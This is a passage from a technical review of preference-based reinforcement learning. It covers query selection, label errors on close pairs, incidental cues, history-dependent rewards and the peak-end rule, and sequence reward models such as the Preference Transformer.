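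To calculate information gain, a learner needs a varied collection of plausible reward models, which is expensive if it has to train every network separately. Zhou and Biyik train only one. They take 420 training steps on eight labeled pairs and save snapshots of the network's weights along the way. From these they work out 200 directions in which the weights can vary, and they describe every candidate network by its position along those directions:

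$$\theta = Az + \theta_*$$

Here $\theta_*$ is the trained network's weights, $A$ holds the directions, and $z$ is a list of 200 numbers. The learner keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over $z$ and updates it after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking an uncertain quantity from noisy measurements. Drawing 100 reward models from this distribution takes little computation. Training was roughly five times as fast as with an ensemble of five networks.

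They compared this subspace method with four other ways of representing uncertainty, on 12 tasks with 12 random seeds each. A script labelled the 50-step clips and got roughly 5–15% of the labels wrong. The table shows how much faster each method improved its predictions on 3,000 unseen pairs when it chose queries by information gain instead of at random.

| How the learner represents uncertainty | Gain over random queries | p-value |
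|---|---|---|
| Five separate networks | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| A bell curve around one trained network | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Random samples of the last layer's weights | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
| Subspace method | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| One network with random units switched off | −0.02 | 0.825 |

The subspace method thus gained only about 0.01 from choosing its queries, and Zhou and Biyik conclude that its active version is only on par with its random one. When both methods chose their queries, the subspace method scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble. With random queries, it must therefore still have beaten the ensemble with chosen queries by about 0.04, so the learner's use of its labels mattered more here than the choice of which labels to collect.

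Information gain was still the safest selection rule Zhou and Biyik tried. Choosing queries by disagreement or plain entropy made at least one of the five methods perform worse than choosing them at random. But better reward predictions didn't lead to better behaviour, since policies trained on the rewards from all five active methods performed similarly. None of the methods predicted crowd workers' labels well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences between the workers, because their method assumes a single labeler with one set of preferences.

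### Pairs that people can't tell apart

The most useful query for training the reward model may be the hardest for the labeler to answer. Mu and colleagues show why with a simple theoretical model in which each reward model estimates the difference between two clips' returns with the same typical error. The closer the true returns are, the more the predicted probabilities vary between reward models, because the logistic curve is steepest where the difference is zero.

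For example, suppose three models estimate a difference as 1 too low, exactly right and 1 too high. If the true difference is 0, they predict 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73, with a variance of 0.036. If the true difference is 4, they predict 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99, with a variance of 0.0003. Disagreement sampling therefore gives the near-tie a score about 120 times as high. Information gain also favours the near-tie, but only by a factor of about 12.

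People are least reliable on such pairs, as Mu and colleagues found when they tested their own labels. The theory is incomplete, though, because equal returns don't imply similar behaviour. A fast, stumbling run and a slow, steady one may earn the same reward but look very different. The labeler can see the difference but doesn't know which to prefer, and their answer shows how they trade speed against stability. Comparing two nearly identical runs doesn't reveal that trade-off. A good selection rule would keep the first kind of near-tie and drop the second, but a rule based on variance can't distinguish between them.

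Mu and colleagues' remedy, S-EPOA, makes sure that the clips show different behaviour. Before asking any questions, it trains one policy to perform many distinct "skills". The policy receives a list of numbers, $z$, along with the state, and earns a reward for behaving in ways that differ recognisably from one $z$ to another. This takes 500,000 to a million steps. A second network then estimates the total learned reward $R(z)$ of each skill. For each candidate pair, with clips from skills $z_0$ and $z_1$, S-EPOA calculates

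$$\left(1 + |R(z_0) - R(z_1)|\right)\left(1 + \text{variance of the predictions}\right)$$

after rescaling both the gap and the variance to run from 0 to 1, and asks about the highest-scoring pair. A pair with the maximum variance but no gap between skills scores 2, while a pair halfway up both scales scores 2.25.

The test used a script that answers at random if the full trajectories behind the two clips have similar returns. In the strictest setting, returns counted as similar if they differed by less than 30% of the recent average return. The table shows how many of the selected queries the script could answer without guessing.

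| Task | Disagreement | S-EPOA |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged "cheetah", running | 33% | 48% |
| Two-legged walker, running | 24% | 46% |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 36% | 38% |
| Four-legged robot, running | 25% | 29% |

S-EPOA helped a lot on two tasks and barely on the other two. Even when S-EPOA selected the pairs, the script answered at random more than half the time on every task. Random answers are wrong half the time on average, so about 26% of the labels for the running cheetah would be wrong with S-EPOA and 34% with disagreement sampling. The script also bases difficulty on the whole trajectories, which a person comparing two short clips doesn't see.

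In a small human test, the authors gave 20 labels in each of three runs per method, and their labels matched the true reward more often for S-EPOA's queries than for those of three rival methods. S-EPOA also learned faster when a script that never guessed supplied the labels, so its advantage can't come only from easier questions. Pretraining on varied skills improved performance with either selection rule, which suggests that a wide range of behaviour to choose from also mattered.

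Ni and colleagues use a more visual rule for robot arms. SENIOR first draws random pairs of clips and keeps the 30% with the most motion, measured by how widely the positions of the gripper are spread. It then finds the main direction of movement in each clip and chooses pairs whose directions differ most. (The method it uses, principal component analysis, identifies a line but not which way the gripper moves along it. Unless the software settles this in some other way, SENIOR can't reliably tell a leftward reach from a rightward one.)

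Combined with an existing learning algorithm, SENIOR reached an average success rate of 97% on the six robot-arm tasks, compared with 70% for the best rival. It learned to work a door lock almost perfectly from 250 labels, while the other methods needed at least 1,000. But SENIOR changes how the robot explores as well as which clips are paired, and both changes helped. More importantly, a script labeled the pairs without mistakes in the main experiments, so fewer labeling errors can't explain the gain. The clips with more motion may have been more informative. Ni and colleagues don't report testing whether people find the pairs easier to compare.

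Choosing clips with motion can also exclude good behaviour. When a task requires a robot to hold a cup still, SENIOR discards the best clips first.

### When the errors fall on the hardest pairs

Errors on close pairs may do little harm, because confusing two almost equally good clips barely distorts the reward, or they may do great harm, if those are the pairs the learner most needs to resolve. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by flipping a fixed share of a script's labels. In separate conditions, they flipped labels at random, on pairs of physically similar clips, and on pairs for which the current reward model predicted the smallest difference in return.

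They trained policies with RIME, which filters out labels that strongly contradict the reward model's predictions. The table shows the average final return over five runs with 30% of the labels flipped.

| Robot | Random errors | Errors on similar clips | Errors where the reward model is least sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 363 | 517 | 498 |
| HalfCheetah | 473 | 381 | 182 |
| Quadruped | 313 | 214 | 195 |

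The results varied between runs, with standard deviations of roughly 80 to 230. On HalfCheetah, concentrating the errors where the reward model was least sure clearly did the most damage, and with 40% of the labels flipped, the robot learned almost nothing. A filter like RIME's has trouble catching these errors because it looks for labels that disagree strongly with the reward model's prediction. If the model predicts 0.5, neither label does, so the filter misses the wrong one. On Walker, however, both kinds of concentrated error did less harm than random errors.

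The script in the last column always picks the clip with the lower true return, which makes it wrong more often than a person who can't tell the two clips apart and so picks the better one about half the time. Li and colleagues ran no study with people, so it is unclear how closely human errors match those of any of these scripts.

Vision-language models showed a similar pattern. On a task of balancing a pole, the smallest model tested gave the wrong answer for 46% of pairs, mostly when the two images looked alike. The policy trained on its labels still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for a policy trained on labels with the same rate of random errors. The overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to how useful a set of labels is. On a harder task, in which a robot arm pushes a football into a goal, the same model had a similar error rate, but the policy trained on its labels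 failed.

The formula for information gain can account for such errors. Suppose the labeler finds the cluttered and the clear route so hard to compare that they answer at random half the time. The predictions of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90 for their answer then become 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70, and the information gain drops from 0.354 to 0.079 bits. Comparing the walk with the crawl is now more than twice as informative if the labeler finds that pair easy. Christiano and colleagues allowed for random answers, but they assumed the same 10% chance for every pair. To use the correction well, a learner would need to predict which pairs a particular person will find hard. It could estimate this from occasional repeated queries or from how often the person answers "can't tell".

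### Incidental cues in the sample

A reward model learns whatever distinguishes the chosen clips from the rejected ones. Suppose every clip of the robot near its dock shows blue carpet. A reward for getting closer to the dock and a reward for standing on blue carpet then fit the labels equally well. The carpet reward can pass a test on held-out pairs from the same trajectories, and the error appears only when the policy finds blue carpet somewhere else.

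When all the comparisons came from early in training, a Pong agent learned to rally endlessly. Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model captured only part of the true reward, because the policy later visited different states. An untrained player rarely scores, so the early clips presumably differed mainly in whether the player lost a point. In those clips, not losing points was a good sign of better play. Once the policy could return every ball, this sign no longer had anything to do with winning. A script supplied the labels, so the fault lay in the sample of clips rather than the labeler.

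They also used a black rectangle to cover the score in Atari games, because a reward model could learn to read the score instead of learning what good play looks like. In Enduro, a driving game, they trained a car to keep level with the others. The policy managed this much of the time but did worse when the background changed. The reward model may have been the cause, though they don't say whether it was.

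Disagreement sampling can expose a false cue if one reward model has learned to value the carpet and another the dock. The two will give conflicting predictions for a clip of blue carpet far from the dock, and the labeler's answer will show which is right. But this works only if such a clip is among the candidates. If all the models have learned to value the carpet, they will agree, and disagreement sampling won't select the clip. Showing the labeler some random pairs as well can reveal mistakes that the models share.

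## Do human judgements depend on the order and history of events?

However carefully a designer chooses the pairs, a reward model that scores each step on its own can't represent a preference about the order of events. Researchers group several possible causes of such preferences under the name "non-Markovian reward". A robot that delivers coffee in an office can illustrate four of them:

- The goal can refer to the past. Coffee is only worth delivering if someone asked for it. Picking up a key before going to a door and doing exactly two flips in one jump are goals of the same kind.
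- The recorded state can leave something out. The labeler sees in the video that the cup is empty, but the reward model receives only the robot's position.
- Some moments can count more than others. One dropped cup may outweigh twenty seconds of careful driving.
- The labeler's memory can affect the judgement. They may have forgotten an early spill by the end of the clip, or be so annoyed by it that they mark down everything afterwards.

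Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, cover most of these cases with one formula, in which the reward for a step also depends on a hidden state $h$:

$$G = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t)$$

$G$ is the score of the whole trajectory, and $\delta$ is a rule that updates the hidden state $h$ after every step. The hidden state can be a feature of the environment that the person sees but the recorded state omits, or something in the person, such as their mood. In the simulated tasks, an agent had to enter a treasure zone, and the recorded state contained only the agent's position. One version of the zone deducted one point per step for the first 50 steps and gave one point per step after that. Another gave no points unless the agent had already collected a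 key. A script supplied all the scores, so these experiments can show whether a model recovers a dependence on history, but not whether people's judgements depend on history.

A designer needs to know what $h$ stands for because each cause requires a different remedy, even though a model can fit this formula without that knowledge.

| Cause | What would point to it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Goal refers to the past | The preference remains when the labeler can replay both clips and read a list of events | Record the past event in the state |
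| State omits information | A per-step reward predicts the labels once it receives an extra measurement of the present moment | Add the measurement |
| Some moments count more | The same event affects the choice more in one clip than in another | Weight the steps |
| Labeler's memory | The choice changes after a replay, a delay or a different previous query | Help the labeler remember |

### Two patterns in the labels

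Suppose that a guide robot either bows (A) or points to the exit (B), and returns to the same resting posture after each gesture. The reward model then receives the same state and action for a bow whether it comes first or second. If labelers reliably prefer a bow followed by pointing, AB, to the reverse, BA, no equally weighted per-step reward can explain their choice, because

$$r(A) + r(B) = r(B) + r(A)$$

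The Bradley-Terry model predicts a probability of 0.5, whatever the two rewards are.

Weights on the positions can fix this. If the first gesture has weight $w_1$ and the second $w_2$, the lead of AB over BA is

$$(w_1 - w_2)\,(r(A) - r(B))$$

With weights of 2 and 1, a reward of 1 for bowing and 0 for pointing, the lead is 1 and the predicted probability is 0.73. Weights of 1 and 2 with rewards of 0 and 1 give the same result. Asking people to compare bowing twice with pointing twice can distinguish these explanations, since the first implies that they prefer bowing twice and the second implies the opposite. Discounting makes the weights fall over time, so it can give the first set of weights but not the second.

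Positive weights fail if people prefer AB (bowing then pointing) to both AA and BB. AB scores higher than AA only if pointing has the higher reward, and higher than BB only if bowing does. Giving each gesture a separate reward in each position still works, with bowing rewarded more at the start and pointing rewarded more at the end. This is equivalent to including the step number in the state.

Now let A mean pointing left and B mean pointing right, with the exit at the end of both corridors. Pointing the same way twice is clear, but pointing one way and then the other is confusing, so people prefer both AA and BB to both AB and BA. Let $f_1$ be the reward for a gesture in the first position and $f_2$ the reward for it in the second. Two of these preferences then require

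$$AA \succ AB: \quad f_1(A) + f_2(A) > f_1(A) + f_2(B) \;\Rightarrow\; f_2(A) > f_2(B)$$

$$BB \succ BA: \quad f_1(B) + f_2(B) > f_1(B) + f_2(A) \;\Rightarrow\; f_2(B) > f_2(A)$$

They can't both be true, so no reward that adds up a separate term for each position can fit the judgements. The reward for the second gesture has to depend on the first.

| Labels | Same reward in any position | Positive position weights | Separate reward for each position | Reward that depends on the previous step |
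|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB over BA | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AB over AA, BB and BA | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AA and BB over AB and BA | No | No | No | Yes |

The argument also works for noisy labelers. If labelers choose AA over AB 80% of the time, any Bradley-Terry model whose score is a sum of separate terms predicts that they choose BB over BA 20% of the time if it fits the first choice exactly. If they actually make both choices 80% of the time, such a model's best prediction is 50% for each, which gives an average loss of 0.69, compared with 0.50 for a model that takes the first gesture into account.

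Judging by regret or by a forecast of what happens next wouldn't explain the last pattern either, because both accounts add only a term for the clip's starting state and a term for its ending state. They could explain a preference for AB over BA if the clips ended in different states. Real robots seldom return to the same posture between events, so when clips are cut at random, swapping two events usually changes the states between them too. A researcher would probably have to stage comparisons in which only the order changes.

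### Which tasks a per-step reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked more generally which tasks per-step rewards can express. They define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. A reward function expresses the task if its discounted totals agree with the set or the ranking. For each definition, they prove that some tasks have no such reward function. One example is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is, when the state contains only the agent's position.

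Another of their examples resembles the guide with two corridors. An agent has two states and two actions, and must take a different action in each state, but it doesn't matter which action goes with which state. Suppose that it visits both states whatever it does. If $V_{12}$ is the total for taking action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, then

$$V_{12} + V_{21} = V_{11} + V_{22}$$

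If the two acceptable policies both earn the highest possible total, the other two must earn it as well, so the reward can't rule them out. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives another form of the same ordering, in which policies that do AB or BA rank above those that do AA or BB. No Markovian reward can express this ordering, but a reward machine can. A reward machine has a few internal states, changes state as events occur, and assigns rewards accordingly.

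Abel and colleagues also tried to find out how common such tasks are. In small environments, typically with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward function. Fewer sets had one when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. However, the goals people care about aren't random sets of policies, so we can't infer from these results how often a real task would lack a matching reward function.

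The proofs come with an efficient algorithm for cases where the number of states is finite. Each statement that one trajectory is better than another is then a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and the algorithm either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or establishes that none exist. A researcher could apply it directly to a set of human comparisons. The main difficulty is noise, because a single mistaken label can make the inequalities contradict each other even if the person judges trajectories by a simple sum of rewards. The researcher would need to repeat each query and use only the reliable answers.

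Some tasks on the list are irrelevant to clip comparisons. For example, no reward can separate two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches, but no clip could show that difference either. More importantly, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that the results apply to rewards that are Markovian in the same state space. A designer who can change what the state records can avoid many of the limits.

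### What memory in the state repairs

*Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) describes a robot that earns a reward for delivering coffee only if someone requested it earlier, perhaps within a certain number of steps. Deliveries with and without a request can look identical when the cup arrives, so the reward depends on the history. One extra state variable that records whether a request is outstanding can replace the full history. A request switches the variable on and a delivery switches it off, so the reward again depends only on the present state.

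Bacchus and colleagues automated this repair. The designer writes each goal as a formula in a logic with operators for the past, such as "previously", "at some time in the past" and "since". A formula might require that coffee has arrived and that nobody has received any since the last request. The algorithm works out what the robot must remember to check each formula, adds that information to the states, and moves the reward to these expanded states. Ordinary planning methods can then find the best policy.

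To set a deadline, the designer must replace the on-off variable with a countdown. The designer can also reward speed, for instance by giving one reward for delivery within one step of the request, another for delivery within two steps and a third for delivery within three. A delivery after one step earns all three rewards, while one after three steps earns only the last.

The guide with two corridors needs to remember its previous gesture, and a robot that has to do exactly two flips needs a counter. A complete log of the past would handle every case, but no two moments would share a state, so the learner would have to generalise between different histories. Abel and colleagues give this growth in complexity as one reason to study Markovian rewards first.

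*RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) uses memory of this kind to produce labels. An automaton, a simple machine with a finite number of states, tracks which subgoals an agent has completed in the right order. It scores each trajectory by the number of completed subgoals, minus a small penalty for the distance to the next one, and labels the higher-scoring one as preferred. The agent receives the automaton's state as part of its own, so it can learn different behaviour before and after a subgoal. The labels depend on order by design, and no people are involved in producing them.

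Adding memory to the state helps only if the designer knows what to record, and Bacchus and colleagues warn that working this out by hand takes considerable cleverness. The labeler needs the same information. If a 1.5-second clip shows the robot at the door, and the robot collected the key ten seconds before the clip began, the labeler can't tell whether it did things in the right order. Their answers will be the same whether or not it collected the key, so no reward model can learn the rule from them. Goals that refer to the past may therefore need longer clips or an on-screen record of earlier events.

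A labeler's memory is even harder to add, because it isn't part of the robot's world. Suppose a labeler judges each clip by its worst moment. That moment depends on where the clip starts, so a running record of the worst moment since the episode began would be wrong for a clip cut from the middle.

### Cold water and the peak-end rule

The best-known evidence that people don't judge an experience by adding up its moments comes from studies of pain. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked 32 male students to put a hand in cold water twice. In the short trial, the students kept one hand in painfully cold 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water slowly warmed by about one degree, which most found less painful but still unpleasant. Half the students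 did the long trial first, to balance out any effect of order.

The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 chose the long one, although it contained all the pain of the short trial and more. They had rated their discomfort from 0 to 14 during the trials. The average was about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials and fell by 2.7 points during the long trial's extra half-minute. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11 were almost evenly split.

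When the researchers repeated the experiment without the discomfort scale, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial. This result is weak on its own, since a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 10% of the time. Across both experiments, 46 of 69 people chose the long trial, which involved more pain. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

Kahneman and colleagues explain the choice by the peak-end rule, which predicts a person's overall judgement by averaging the most intense moment and the last one. If we take 8.4 as the worst moment of both trials, the short trial scores 8.4 and the long one about 7. The rule gives no weight to how long an experience lasts, which psychologists call duration neglect. On average, students judged correctly which trial was longer, but their choices correlated at only 0.16 with this judgement, compared with 0.80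 for which trial they remembered as more uncomfortable.

In the peak-end rule, the position of the peak depends on what happens in the clip, so fixed position weights can't represent the rule. In a two-step clip, for example, each step might be a smooth stride or a stumble. If the second step is smooth, replacing a stumble in the first step with a smooth stride improves the judgement. If the second step is a stumble, the same replacement leaves the judgement unchanged, because the worst moment and the last moment are both still stumbles. Adding separate terms for the two positions can't reproduce this, because the replacement would have the same effect in both cases.

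### How far the psychology has held up

Later work supports the peak-end rule in some settings and not in others. A meta-analysis by Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, found a large peak-end effect, stronger than the effects of duration, of the beginning, or of the least intense moment, but comparable to that of the overall average. When two clips have the same length, the one with the higher average also has the higher partial return. A rule that predicts judgements about as well as the average does is therefore no reason to give up partial return. A clip with a high peak and a good ending also tends to have a high average, so the two rules will often pick the same clip.

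*Mental effort and discomfort* reports that, for a demanding mental task, the average, the peak and the end each explained a part of people's later judgements that the others didn't. The total did not predict those judgements. This is further evidence of duration neglect, but also evidence against a pure peak-end rule.

*No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults* (2019) reports three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97 that failed to reproduce the peak-end effect for small pleasures. In every age group, people who received a very desirable gift followed by a less desirable one were no less satisfied than people who received only the first, contrary to the rule.

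The influence of the peak and end also depends on timing and intensity. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reviews earlier work in which this influence weakened over time, with the change coming somewhere between three and seven weeks after the experience. When people rated an ordinary day, the average of their feelings, weighted by how long each lasted, best predicted their rating, and the end of the day hardly mattered. Back (2025) found that peak and end effects also depend on whether people are asked for a global judgement or something more specific.

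### From felt experience to videos of agents

The students in the cold-water experiment remembered their own pain, whereas a labeler watches a robot that feels none. Two earlier studies described by Kahneman and colleagues are closer to the labeler's task. In one, people read a series of discomfort ratings that another person had supposedly given every five minutes, and then judged the whole episode. The peak and the end together accounted for 94% of the variation in their judgements, and adding duration raised this by only 3 percentage points. They judged the series 2-5-8 to be much worse than 2-5-8-4, although the second is the same series with five more minutes of discomfort.

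In the other study, doctors and nurses judged how much discomfort patients had felt during colonoscopies that lasted from 4 to 69 minutes. The staff didn't see the ratings that patients gave each minute, but their judgements also followed the worst and final moments and were unrelated to duration. People can therefore apply something like the peak-end rule to an experience they only observe. But the staff were judging how someone felt rather than how well someone performed a task.

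Duration neglect should seldom matter when the two clips in a query are equally long, but it could still affect how labelers judge events within a clip. For example, a labeler might mark a robot down for falling over but pay little attention to whether it then lies on the floor for one second or three.

Labelers also have less need to rely on memory, because clips often last only a second or two and can be compared side by side. The mistake Kahneman and colleagues described appeared when people compared two experiences in retrospect. They doubted that their students would have kept a hand in the water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds. Complete episodes are more likely to cause similar problems, particularly if the labeler watches them one after the other and can't replay them.

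When a clip shows an agent, people may prefer a good ending because they value the situation the agent ends up in, as in the delivery game. To separate this from an effect of memory, an experiment would need clips that contain the same events and end in the same situation, and differ only in the order of events.

Instructions can also create a peak effect. Under the 2017 Atari rule, any frame of the player dying makes a clip bad. Taken literally, this implies that two deaths are no worse than one, which no sum of per-step rewards can reproduce. A penalty of −10 for each death would still give almost the right answer whenever only one of the clips contained a death, and would go wrong mainly when both did. A per-step reward can therefore be theoretically wrong and still do little harm.

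Kim and colleagues cite a study of eye movements in video games as evidence that some moments matter more. Players took longer to react and moved their eyes several times when a situation could lead to a large reward or penalty. This shows that critical moments demand attention from players, who have to decide what to do. A person comparing finished clips might attend to the same moments, but the study didn't test that.

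Whether a reward model should learn such effects depends on their cause. If people care that requests come before deliveries, the model needs to represent that order. If they rate an episode too highly because they underweight an early collision, a model that predicts their labels perfectly will pass the mistake on to the policy. A robot trained on peak-end judgements could learn to follow rough handling with a few gentle movements, even when stopping sooner would be better.

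### Disagreement between people and a scripted teacher

Kim and colleagues themselves labelled three-second clips of simulated robots and compared their answers with a scripted teacher's. They call the rate of disagreement "quite high" on all tasks and conclude that the script misses the context of the agent's behaviour.

In one example, a four-legged "ant" has to reach a goal in a maze. The script gave the higher ranking to the clip in which the ant was closer to the goal, but the human labeler preferred the other clip because the closer ant had flipped over. The instructions for each task show why the script and the labeler might disagree.

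| Robot | Instructions to labelers | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze | Mark down falling, hovering or moving away from the goal, even if the ant is closer to it | Given only near the goal |
| One-legged hopper | Mark down unsteady landings, even if the robot travels further | Forward speed, a cost for effort and a bonus for survival |
| Two-legged walker | Mark down abnormal walking and imminent falls, even if the robot travels further | Same as for the hopper |
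| Robot arm | Give priority to grasping the object | A sparse reward for the task |

The human labels and the script's labels therefore reflected different goals. The ant's task reward has no penalty for flipping over, and the walker's survival bonus doesn't penalise an odd gait. But someone who knows the ant's orientation and velocity can see all of its listed faults in a single moment. A per-step reward that penalised lying upside down would have agreed with the human label in the example. In an appendix, Kim and colleagues attribute such cases to the script's inability to balance several objectives. That is a reason to use a better reward, but it doesn't show that the reward has to depend on history.

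It is also unclear how the script chose between the two ants. If the reward was zero except near the goal, most pairs of clips would tie, and the script would not prefer the closer ant. If many pairs tied, they would count as disagreements whenever the human labeler had a preference, whether or not history affected that preference.

Human inconsistency probably also accounts for some of the disagreement, since Lyu and colleagues found that people sometimes change their answer when they see a pair again. A better test would match the script's scoring to people's priorities, including the penalties for falling, and compare the remaining disagreement with how often people change their own answers. If people still consistently preferred one of two clips that had equal scores and differed only in the order of events, history would be a much more likely explanation.

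Kim and colleagues also knew the tasks well. They labelled the clips themselves because crowd workers can be unreliable and take effort to train. This probably reduced careless mistakes, but it meant that the people giving the labels had also written the instructions and expected critical moments and context to matter.

### The double backflip

The backflip experiment is better evidence of a need for history. Kim and colleagues wanted a simulated hopper to turn over twice in each jump. Their reward model was a transformer, a neural network that can take in a sequence of steps. The policy first explored for 10,000 steps without task reward. The researchers then gave 100 labels at each of three stages, 10,000 steps apart, and the reward model used all the labels so far to update the rewards of past experience. After 300 labels, the hopper had learned to do double backflips. A hopper trained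 with a per-step reward model failed to learn them.

Christiano and colleagues had taught the same kind of robot to do single backflips with a per-step reward. In a double backflip, the robot may pass through the same posture at the same speed in both turns. If the state doesn't include how many turns the robot has completed since take-off, a per-step reward can't encourage the second turn and penalise a third.

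How far this applies to the hopper depends on how the simulator records its angle. If the angle returns to zero after each full turn, the state doesn't include the number of turns. If the angle keeps growing, the state includes the total number of turns, and the reward model needs only the angle at take-off to calculate the number in the current jump. Height and vertical speed can also help, since the first turn happens mostly on the way up and the second mostly on the way down.

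A Markovian reward might produce double flips without counting them. A robot rewarded for spinning backwards quickly in the air will turn over as many times as it can, and for a robot of a certain strength this might be exactly twice. The failure of the per-step model therefore doesn't prove that every per-step reward would fail. The comparison also changed both the type of network and its access to history. A transformer restricted to one step at a time would have been a closer comparison. Kim and colleagues give no success rates for either model on this task.

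The labelers in this experiment had decided in advance to count flips. They succeeded with 300 queries, which suggests that people can use clip comparisons to teach a goal that depends on past events, if the clips are long enough to show the whole jump. The experiment does not show whether the same people would judge ordinary running or walking by its history.

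## How do sequence reward models represent history and weight the steps?

The simplest way to give a reward model some history is to feed it several recent observations at once. For Atari, Christiano and colleagues stacked the last four images, each 84 by 84 pixels, and their network produced one reward for the whole stack. In Pong, this lets the network use the ball's direction as well as its position, which is all a single image shows. At 15 images per second, though, the stack spans only a fifth of a second. Including the moment a player picked up a key ten seconds ago would take 150 images, or about a million numbers per step instead of 28,000.

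The recurrent network they suggested for longer histories processes one step at a time and updates a fixed-size memory, so its input stays the same size however long the history gets. The difficulty is learning what to store.

### Learning what to remember

Early and colleagues built reward models from a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that learns which parts of its memory to keep and which to overwrite at each step. This memory serves as the hidden state $h$ in their formula for history-dependent rewards.

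They treat reward learning as a case of multiple instance learning, in which a learner gets a bag of items with one label for the bag and none for the items. Here the bag is a trajectory, the items are its steps, and the label $G$ is the trajectory's total reward. The simplest methods of this kind ignore the order of the items, but an LSTM processes them in sequence. Training minimises the squared error of the predicted totals:

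$$\sum_i \left(G_i - \sum_t \hat r_{i,t}\right)^2$$

The label contains no step rewards, so the researchers had to decide how to get them out of the network. They compared three designs:

- **Total first.** The network predicts the total from its memory at the end of the trajectory. To find the reward for a step, the researchers then ask for a prediction just before and just after that step, and take the difference.
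- **Steps first.** The network outputs a reward from its memory after every step, and the predicted total is the sum of these rewards.
- **Steps first, with a shortcut.** The network also sees the current state and action when it outputs the reward, so its memory only has to hold information about the past.

The first design has a weakness in that training checks only the last predicted total. Suppose it predicts totals of 3, 40 and 5 after one, two and three steps, and the true total is 5. The inferred rewards are then 3, 37 and −35, which add up correctly even though training never checked the first two predictions.

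Some of the tests are very simple. In one, each step shows a number and whether a switch is on, and the number counts as reward only if the switch is on. In another, each step shows only whether someone pressed the switch, so the learner must remember its position. A model without memory could learn the first task but not the second. A third test replaces the switch with a dial that each step turns up or down, and the reward is the dial's reading multiplied by another number.

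The agent tasks included the treasure zone that gives a reward only after the agent has visited the key, and a treasure zone that moves from side to side. In another task, the agent's charge rises by 0.02 per step to a maximum of 1, and the treasure gives a reward equal to the current charge at every step. The hardest task was a lunar lander that had to spend 50 steps on its pad, then take off and hover. The recorded state didn't include the number of steps spent on the pad.

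The table gives the mean squared error of the predictions on two of these tasks, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Key task, totals | Key task, steps | Dial, totals | Dial, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.76 | 0.011 | 5.49 | 0.954 |
| LSTM, total first | 0.36 | 0.010 | 0.43 | 0.244 |
| LSTM, steps first | 0.49 | 0.002 | 0.11 | 0.026 |
| LSTM, steps first with shortcut | 0.39 | 0.001 | 0.12 | 0.022 |

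On the key task, the total-first model predicted the totals best, but its step rewards were hardly better than those of a model with no memory. A few bad runs may explain the poor step rewards, since the 0.010 figure has a standard error of 0.008. The result shows that a model can predict labels well while assigning credit badly. Across the five agent tasks, the shortcut model predicted both totals and steps best on average.

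Early and colleagues also swapped some of the labels between trajectories. On nearly every measure, they had to swap at least 30% before the shortcut model did as badly as the model without memory did with correct labels.

They limited the LSTM's memory to two numbers, which let them plot its contents. On the key task, the shortcut model's memory formed separate groups for "key" and "no key". It also varied with the agent's horizontal position, which does not affect the treasure's reward. On the lander task, the memory changed sharply at 50 steps on the pad.

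These conditions were favourable because the researchers knew beforehand that two numbers would be enough, which nobody knows about a human labeler. The labels were also exact totals, which contain far more information than a choice between two clips. But the same network can learn from comparisons if its summed rewards go into the Bradley-Terry formula, and Kim and colleagues adapted the shortcut model in this way to compare it with their own.

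### Inside the Preference Transformer

An LSTM has to decide what to store before it knows what will matter later. A transformer keeps a representation of every earlier step and can look back at any of them. Early and colleagues thought transformers a poor fit for their purpose because they have no single memory that passes from step to step. Kim and colleagues used one anyway, in a reward model called the Preference Transformer. It scores a clip of $H$ steps as follows:

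1. It turns each state and each action into an embedding, a list of 256 numbers, and adds another list that encodes the step number. A 100-step clip produces 200 embeddings, since every step has a state and an action.
2. A causal transformer combines information from different steps. It uses self-attention, in which each position takes a weighted average of information from other positions. A mask blocks all later positions, so the output for step $t$, written $x_t$, depends only on steps 1 to $t$.
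3. A preference attention layer turns each $x_t$ into a single number, the reward $\hat r_t$, and two lists of numbers, a query vector $q_t$ and a key vector $k_t$. (These query vectors have nothing to do with the queries that labelers answer.)
4. For each pair of steps $i$ and $t$, the layer multiplies $q_i$ and $k_t$ entry by entry and adds up the results. It then rescales the numbers in each row $i$ so that they are positive and sum to 1. This layer has no mask, so every row covers the whole clip.
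5. The average of column $t$ is the importance weight of step $t$, and the clip's score is the weighted sum of the rewards.

In symbols, the weight and the score are

$$w_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_t)}{\sum_{t'=1}^{H}\exp(q_i \cdot k_{t'})}, \qquad \text{score} = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\,\hat r_t$$

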